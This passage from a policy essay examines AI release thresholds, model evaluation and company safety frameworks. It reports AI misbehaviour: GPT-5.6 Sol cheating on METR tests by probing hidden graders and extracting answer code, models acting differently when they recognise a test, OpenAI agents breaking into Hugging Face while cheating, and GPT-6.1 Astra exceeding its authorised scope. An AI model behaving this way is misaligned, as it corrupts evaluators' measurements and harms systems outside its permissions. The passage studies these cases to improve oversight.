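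Roberts's argument has some force for AI. Deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for better medicine or stronger cyber defence is partly a question of values, and technical experts have no special right to answer it. Insulation also protects an overseer who is wrong. If voters elect a government that rightly thinks a threshold is too strict, they may have to wait years for it to change.

One solution is to insulate only the factual judgement from political control. Elected legislators could set the cut-off of 40 simulated break-ins and its consequence, while an independent body would run the test and report the score. This would keep the score out of a president's control while letting voters change the rule through their representatives. It works less well when legislators can't say in advance what to measure, which is the main argument for discretion.

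### Bills before the new Congress

Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. Most of the ideas come from Democrats, but the bill closest to California's approach is Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require independent audits, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

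The Secretary is a political appointee, so the bill gives the final decision to the kind of official whom supporters of insulation distrust. Sexton also points out that the bill wouldn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model. It therefore creates a way to stop some dangerous models but not a release threshold.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other plans:

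| Sponsor | Proposal | Who would oversee developers |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | A federal agency |
| Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | Ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones | An independent AI safety agency |
| Senator Mark Warner | Test and verify models | A process led by NIST |
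| Representative Ted Lieu | Make developers able to shut their systems down | The Homeland Security Secretary, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| Representative-elect Scott Wiener | Set safety standards, with fines for breaking them | Independent verifiers |

After *Slaughter*, a new agency would probably be less independent than its sponsors hope. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warns against letting the executive shut down models, and prefers clear-cut thresholds and a role for a judge. Federal judges would be better insulated than any agency head, since the president can't dismiss them. But they can't test a model themselves, so they would have to rely on evidence from the government, the developer or outside experts.

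Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most will then need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes. President Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle, because overriding it would take two-thirds of each house.

Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI into a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. This might solve the centre's staffing problem but wouldn't protect it from political pressure, since the same officials would still be in charge and Congress would normally have to renew the money. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees for AI-related jobs, which gives it some influence over who runs an agency but not over what the president tells its leaders to do.

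If de Figueiredo is right, the prospects for an insulated overseer depend partly on who expects to win in 2028. Democrats who expect to take the White House might prefer to wait and build an agency they can control. Republicans who expect to lose it would have more reason to compromise now, but they might want to insulate light regulation rather than a strict threshold. Londono sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for a light-touch law. If that law also pre-empted the states, a later government would need a new act of Congress to set a strict release threshold, and until then no state could set one.

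## Can outsiders tell whether a model has crossed a threshold?

A judge deciding whether to stop a model's release would need a reliable test result, as would a commission with a fixed cut-off, a laboratory that draws its tasks by lot, or an official who judges each model individually. Such results are harder to get than one might think from the invented rule with 100 simulated break-ins. When the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it arrived at three estimates of the same ability, and the highest was more than twenty times the lowest.

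### From raw runs to a score

METR (2026) wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, as in the earlier example of an 80-hour threshold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR fits a curve to results like these, of roughly this form:

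chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 11.3 hours and *k* equal to 1, a model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks but only 32% of 24-hour tasks.

Choosing the tasks involves judgement. These tasks are all about software, so nobody can infer from the time horizon whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A capable model also completes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated time horizon depends heavily on a few long ones.

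### How hard the testers try

Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They can give the model more attempts, better tools or more time to reason. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in in 10% of its attempts. Testers who give it one attempt will probably conclude that it can't break in, but with ten attempts it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

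The harness, or the software around the model, can matter even more. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 scores for Astra of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

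The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
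| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and the threshold were 80%, Astra would be below it in every row with one harness and above it in every row with the other. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000, so a small budget doesn't explain the lower score.

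ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer designed. An overseer worried about attackers would care more about the second result, since attackers would use whatever works best. But the two results are easy to confuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

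Sol's low score was partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company tripled the score by changing two settings. Strands Agents, which offers software for running AI agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

A high score can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that these testers didn't bring it out with this harness and budget. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold has little reason to look for a better harness. Models can also recognise tests and behave more carefully during them, as G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”* reported of an Anthropic model in 2025. This may lead testers to underestimate the harm a model could do.

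### Does cheating count?

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

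Someone has to decide how to score such runs. Suppose a model tries a 24-hour task ten times. It cheats in six runs, and of the other four, it succeeds in two and fails in two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR faced this choice across all its tasks. The table applies METR's results to a hypothetical law that bars the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

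| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Dropped those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to succeed honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Dropping the runs avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success seems a bad way to measure programming skill, but it might be the best of the three rules for a cyber capability threshold. A model that breaks into its own test to find the answer has some of the skill that worries the overseer.

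The testers must also catch the cheating, because a run where they miss it counts as an honest success under every rule. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have found a different rate with the same model.

### From a score to a verdict

Even with an agreed scoring rule, the overseer has to decide how to handle uncertainty. METR's standard rule gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour threshold. A law based on the estimate alone would allow the release. A law that required the developer to show that its model was very probably below 24 hours would block it, because the upper end of the interval is above the threshold. If METR had dropped the cheating runs, the estimate would have been 71 hours, which is over the threshold, but the lower end of the interval would have been 13 hours, which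 is under it. A law that put the burden of proof on the government might then still allow the release.

METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It based its verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model didn't meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The verdict may well be right, but it depends partly on results from the company whose model was being tested, and METR couldn't tell from a trend whether a particular model had jumped ahead of it.

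Weaker models were easier to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 24-hour law would have allowed the release even if it applied to the top of that range.

### Fixing the method in advance

A government could remove some of this freedom by registering the test before anyone runs it, as medical researchers register a trial before they see the results. The registered plan would specify the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the budget and how cheating will be treated. It would also state whether the estimate or one end of the interval determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. The overseer could use sealed commitments to keep the tasks secret until after the test.

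Registration prevents testers from picking the most convenient result, but the registered rule may still be a bad one. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested Sol. If the 24-hour law had relied on that rule, the model would have passed with 11.3 hours, a figure METR didn't trust. The plan should also cover cases where a model crosses the threshold under one reasonable scoring rule but not another. It could require a new test with the loopholes closed, and treat the model as over the threshold until the new result is available. That would give developers a reason to train models that don't cheat.

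A safety margin would help with ordinary measurement error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of the range was about 2.2 times the estimate. If danger began at 24 hours and every measurement were that uncertain, the overseer could set the cut-off at about 11 hours, so that few dangerous models would score below it. But the lower cut-off would also stop some models that aren't dangerous. If task lengths double every four months, as in the earlier example, models would reach it between four and five months sooner.

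The margin needed for Sol would be much wider. Under METR's standard rule, the top of the interval was 3.5 times the estimate, which would put the cut-off just below 7 hours. With the cheating runs dropped, the top was about 160 times the estimate, which would put the cut-off at nine minutes. A cut-off that low would block almost any useful model, so the overseer would need a better test.

### What outside evaluators need

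METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, and it thinks it is reasonable for companies to check such reports for trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

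Outsiders can learn more from evaluators who see more and can explain what they saw. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see, so readers could tell when they were relying on METR's word, though they still couldn't check that evidence. METR published both its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to change the public report as the update described.

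Evaluators who arrive just before a release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final model, which is what outsiders usually test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in internal use and how staff respond to an alarm.

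Access is of limited use without enough time and people. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

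Reporting standards could help readers judge how much weight to give an evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and some evaluators now use it to document the terms they worked under. A report on a release threshold would also need to describe the harness, the budget and the scoring rule, and give the result under the main alternatives to each. ARC Prize has promised to do part of this by publishing scores from both of its harnesses.

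Auditors could also state how confident they are in their findings. In January, Fortune (2026) covered the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that OpenAI's former policy chief founded to promote independent audits of AI companies. The accompanying research paper proposes four assurance levels. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, while Level 4 is meant to give enough confidence for international agreements. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for developers of leading models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

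A legislature could specify in a release threshold how thorough an outside audit must be. Otherwise a developer could present a brief test done through ordinary customer access as if auditors had spent months inside the company. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, but it doesn't specify how much access is enough.

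### What technical attestation can prove

Technical attestation uses cryptography and secure hardware to prove facts about a computer system to people who don't trust its owner. It could establish which model the testers examined and, less completely, how much compute the developer used to train it.

The developer first calculates a hash of the model's weights to identify it, using the same kind of short code that can seal a secret test. A secure chip runs the test and signs a statement that the weights with this hash produced these answers. After the release, secure chips in the developer's data centres can confirm that customers are using weights with the same hash. This would expose a developer that submitted a weaker model for testing than the one it sold. But even a tiny update changes the hash, so the overseer would need a rule for which updates require a new test. Outsiders would also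 have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Compute takes more work to verify. The developer could save snapshots of the weights throughout training, along with the data it used between them. An inspector would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training to check that each snapshot leads to the next. If the developer had faked 10% of the stretches and the inspector repeated 20 of them, the chance of picking at least one fake would be 88%. Chips could also keep signed logs of the work they do. Proving that a developer left nothing out is harder, because it might have done some of the training on chips that nobody was monitoring.

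Attestation can't show that testers brought out everything a model could do. Secure hardware could have confirmed that the same weights produced both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, but an overseer would still have had to choose between 62.7% and 99.9%. Even with signed records of Sol's runs, an overseer would still have had to decide how to score the cheating.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. By early December Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping it.

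Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access to the company's internal systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

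OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The table compares some of the two companies' arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that Anthropic's risk assessors use | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions that it can publicly challenge |
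| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports, after redactions; information from staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, over six weeks | A report on released models only, after redactions |

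Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

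METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, as Mother Jones noted, that this was narrower than METR's October proposal. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but argued that it fell short of what Altman had promised.

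Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in an NPR report, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

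Dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them, could still discourage other employees from telling an outside evaluator about a problem. The company dismissed three people in the weeks after Altman's pledge, and two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

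Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

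These programmes are only partly useful for checking release thresholds. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards, not whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, yet a release threshold has to be applied while a model is still internal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but the public might not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until after its release. Transluce was due to start in early December and hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

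### Which thresholds can outsiders check?

The thresholds that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the ones least closely tied to danger.

Process thresholds are the easiest for outsiders to check. They require a developer to take certain steps before a release, such as publishing a safety report, completing an outside audit or giving the government 30 days with the model. Anyone can see whether a report exists, and an auditor can publish a dated statement that the audit is complete. But a developer could take every step and still release a dangerous model, unless release also requires particular audit results.

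Compute thresholds are the second easiest to check, because inspectors have little room to disagree about the total and attestation can make the underlying records harder to fake. But the public usually can't see those records and has to rely on rough estimates or on an inspector. A developer can also dispute which computation counts, for instance when it trains a new model on the output of an older one.

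It is harder to check safeguard thresholds, such as the rule that a model must complete fewer than 5 of 100 break-ins with its safeguards on. Before the release, outsiders can't test anything without the developer's cooperation. Once the model is public, they can attack the same safeguards a criminal would face, and a working attack is evidence that anyone with access can try to reproduce. Even if they find no working attack, someone more skilled might. The developer can also change the safeguards overnight or give different customers different versions, so last month's result may not apply today.

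Capability thresholds are the hardest for outsiders to check. Testers need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which the public normally doesn't get. They also need a good harness, a large enough budget and a rule for how to treat cheating, and they may have to keep the most dangerous tasks secret. If the cut-off is 40 break-ins, outsiders can show that a model reached it by getting the model to complete 40 under the agreed conditions. If it completes only 30, they can't rule out that it would have reached 40 with a better harness.

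## Do AI companies keep the thresholds they announce?

AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use. A company usually tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the threshold beforehand. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026.

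### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the protection levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could survive and spread without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safeguards a level required.

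By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was in its ninth version. The table lists the main changes, most of them from the policy's changelog.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a general argument that the model is far from the threshold; allows six months between full assessments, up from three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
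| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the threshold for automated AI research twice and the one for new biological and chemical weapons once |

Anthropic had sensible reasons for some of these changes. For example, it found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because it relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet that standard. The company argued that criminals were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, so insiders mattered less. That may be true, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without the deadline.

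Still, the ASL-3 threshold changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a strong case that its latest model was too weak to help with chemical or biological weapons. It had no proof of danger either, but it introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy of this kind. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how the policy got busy teams across the company to cooperate. This is an insider's account. Anthropic (2026) also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the case shows only that the company kept a threshold that was not too expensive to meet.

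### What replaced the pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024 and 2025 versions). Version 3.0 removed that wording. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of its stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

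Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances, which depend on its rivals. Both promises in the latest version apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
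| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |

Suppose three competitors have highly capable models, and two have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. If Anthropic had no lead, neither of its promises would apply, because not every competitor is careful. If each competitor had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three met it would be 51%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it leaves that decision to its own judgement.

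Even the definition of a highly capable model has kept changing. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI must speed up overall progress to meet the definition, not just prevent a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to 40% of its usual rate without AI, and AI kept it at 100%, progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would have been. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a doubling, because the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. The company admits that this threshold has been difficult to define.

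### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so they had not introduced the regulation the company had hoped for. Third, it might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

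Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave everyone involved a reason to deceive themselves that a model hadn't quite crossed a threshold, because declaring it crossed could mean stopping work. He thought Anthropic might cross its higher thresholds within two years, and that to secure its models against state-backed hackers by then, it would have to pause, possibly for years, or restrict its business almost as severely.

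Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but it would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise in a competitive industry. Anthropic's earlier policies had also partly allowed for this problem. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and allow exceptions, but now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if its rivals do.

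### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He replied to Habryka that the conditions had been clear, and that he had never said Anthropic wouldn't change them.

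Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. But he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of these policies, and he thinks people should judge each revision on its merits, because otherwise companies will be afraid to correct mistakes. He also says he has seen few specific examples of people making important decisions because of the pledge.

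The critics don't all think Anthropic should have kept its old policy. Habryka considered the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company credit for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the rule later, but thinks AI companies and governments will find it harder to trust one another's promises. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

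Anthropic may have been right to drop a promise it couldn't sensibly keep, but outsiders may still have good reason to trust its next promise less.

The change also resembles a small political turnover. Karnofsky, who didn't work at Anthropic when it made the pledge, pushed for the change for about a year and then led the rewrite. A company's thresholds can therefore lose their main defenders without an election or a new chief executive.

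### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI has also made its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, more flexible. The first version, published in December 2023, allowed a model's release only if its risk with safeguards in place was rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "High" capability must have them before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

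The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions make the clause easier to check than a private exception. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so a reckless company's release could still lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

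The "Critical" threshold had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new precautions to the early evidence about Astra and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

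On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers and added safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while developers using OpenAI's programming interface would have the task stopped.

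OpenAI deserves some credit for acting while it was still unsure, since a company determined to avoid its own threshold could have kept testing until after the launch. But crossing the highest threshold delayed the model by weeks at most, because the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model once the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Unlike the invented rule with 100 simulated break-ins, the framework sets no numerical limit on the attacks a model may complete with its safeguards on.

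OpenAI was also rewriting its rules just as a model reached Critical, the top of its scale. This may be necessary, since the old rules said little about what comes after that level. But it also lets OpenAI change what its safeguards must achieve when the old standard is hardest to meet.

### The model OpenAI held back

Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an AI agent goes outside its scope if its user asks it to repair one server and it logs into another.

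OpenAI seems to have relied more on judgement than on a stated threshold in this case. The reported problem was that the model acted without permission, whereas the framework's High and Critical thresholds measure capability. OpenAI could have concluded that its safeguards were no longer sufficient, which would fit the framework, but it has not published a limit such as one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks. It had other reasons for caution after the Hugging Face attack, including investigations and bad publicity.

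Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold one back. It's weaker evidence that the company will do so again, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how badly the next model would have to behave to be shelved.

### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind also said, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that the company later replaced its numerical cut-off for AI research with vaguer wording.

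The written consequences in Meta's February 2025 framework are firmer. Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, and would stop developing one it rated "critical", until it had reduced the danger. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same abilities, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new.

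### What the scorecards measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed marking scheme to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

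A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could have received one. The promises were also not release thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score shows that a framework is incomplete or vague by those standards, but it doesn't show whether the company follows it.

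Neither study measures whether companies keep their release thresholds. To do that, researchers would have to compare each release with the framework in force when training began. If they used the framework in force on release day, a company that loosened its threshold the week before would appear to have kept it.

### When California can enforce a company's promise

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above the law's compute threshold to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons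 within 30 days.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Customers and rivals can report a suspected breach. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. These employees may be the only people who know that their company skipped a test.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. If a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million, the developer would save $99 million by releasing the model and paying the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. The threat of a public lawsuit may therefore deter developers more than the fine does.

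In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cyber capability. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI disputed this, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that unclear wording can protect a company, whether or not OpenAI's reading is correct.

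*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Singer and his colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models. They also say that the choices that will shape how the law works for years include how much detail a framework must contain.

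### Clearer promises or vaguer ones?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes a theoretical case for punishing only the companies that break their promises. It models a race between two developers in which cutting corners is faster and cheaper but may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If cutting corners makes work 1.5 times as fast, developers in the model tend to do it whenever the chance of disaster is below 78%, even though they would do better together by being careful whenever that chance is above 33%.

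Promises without penalties aren't enough, because a developer can promise to be careful and then cheat. Han and colleagues found that promises worked when somebody punished the developers that broke them. Developers that had promised nothing could still take risks without punishment, so the arrangement didn't hold back useful work when the danger was low.

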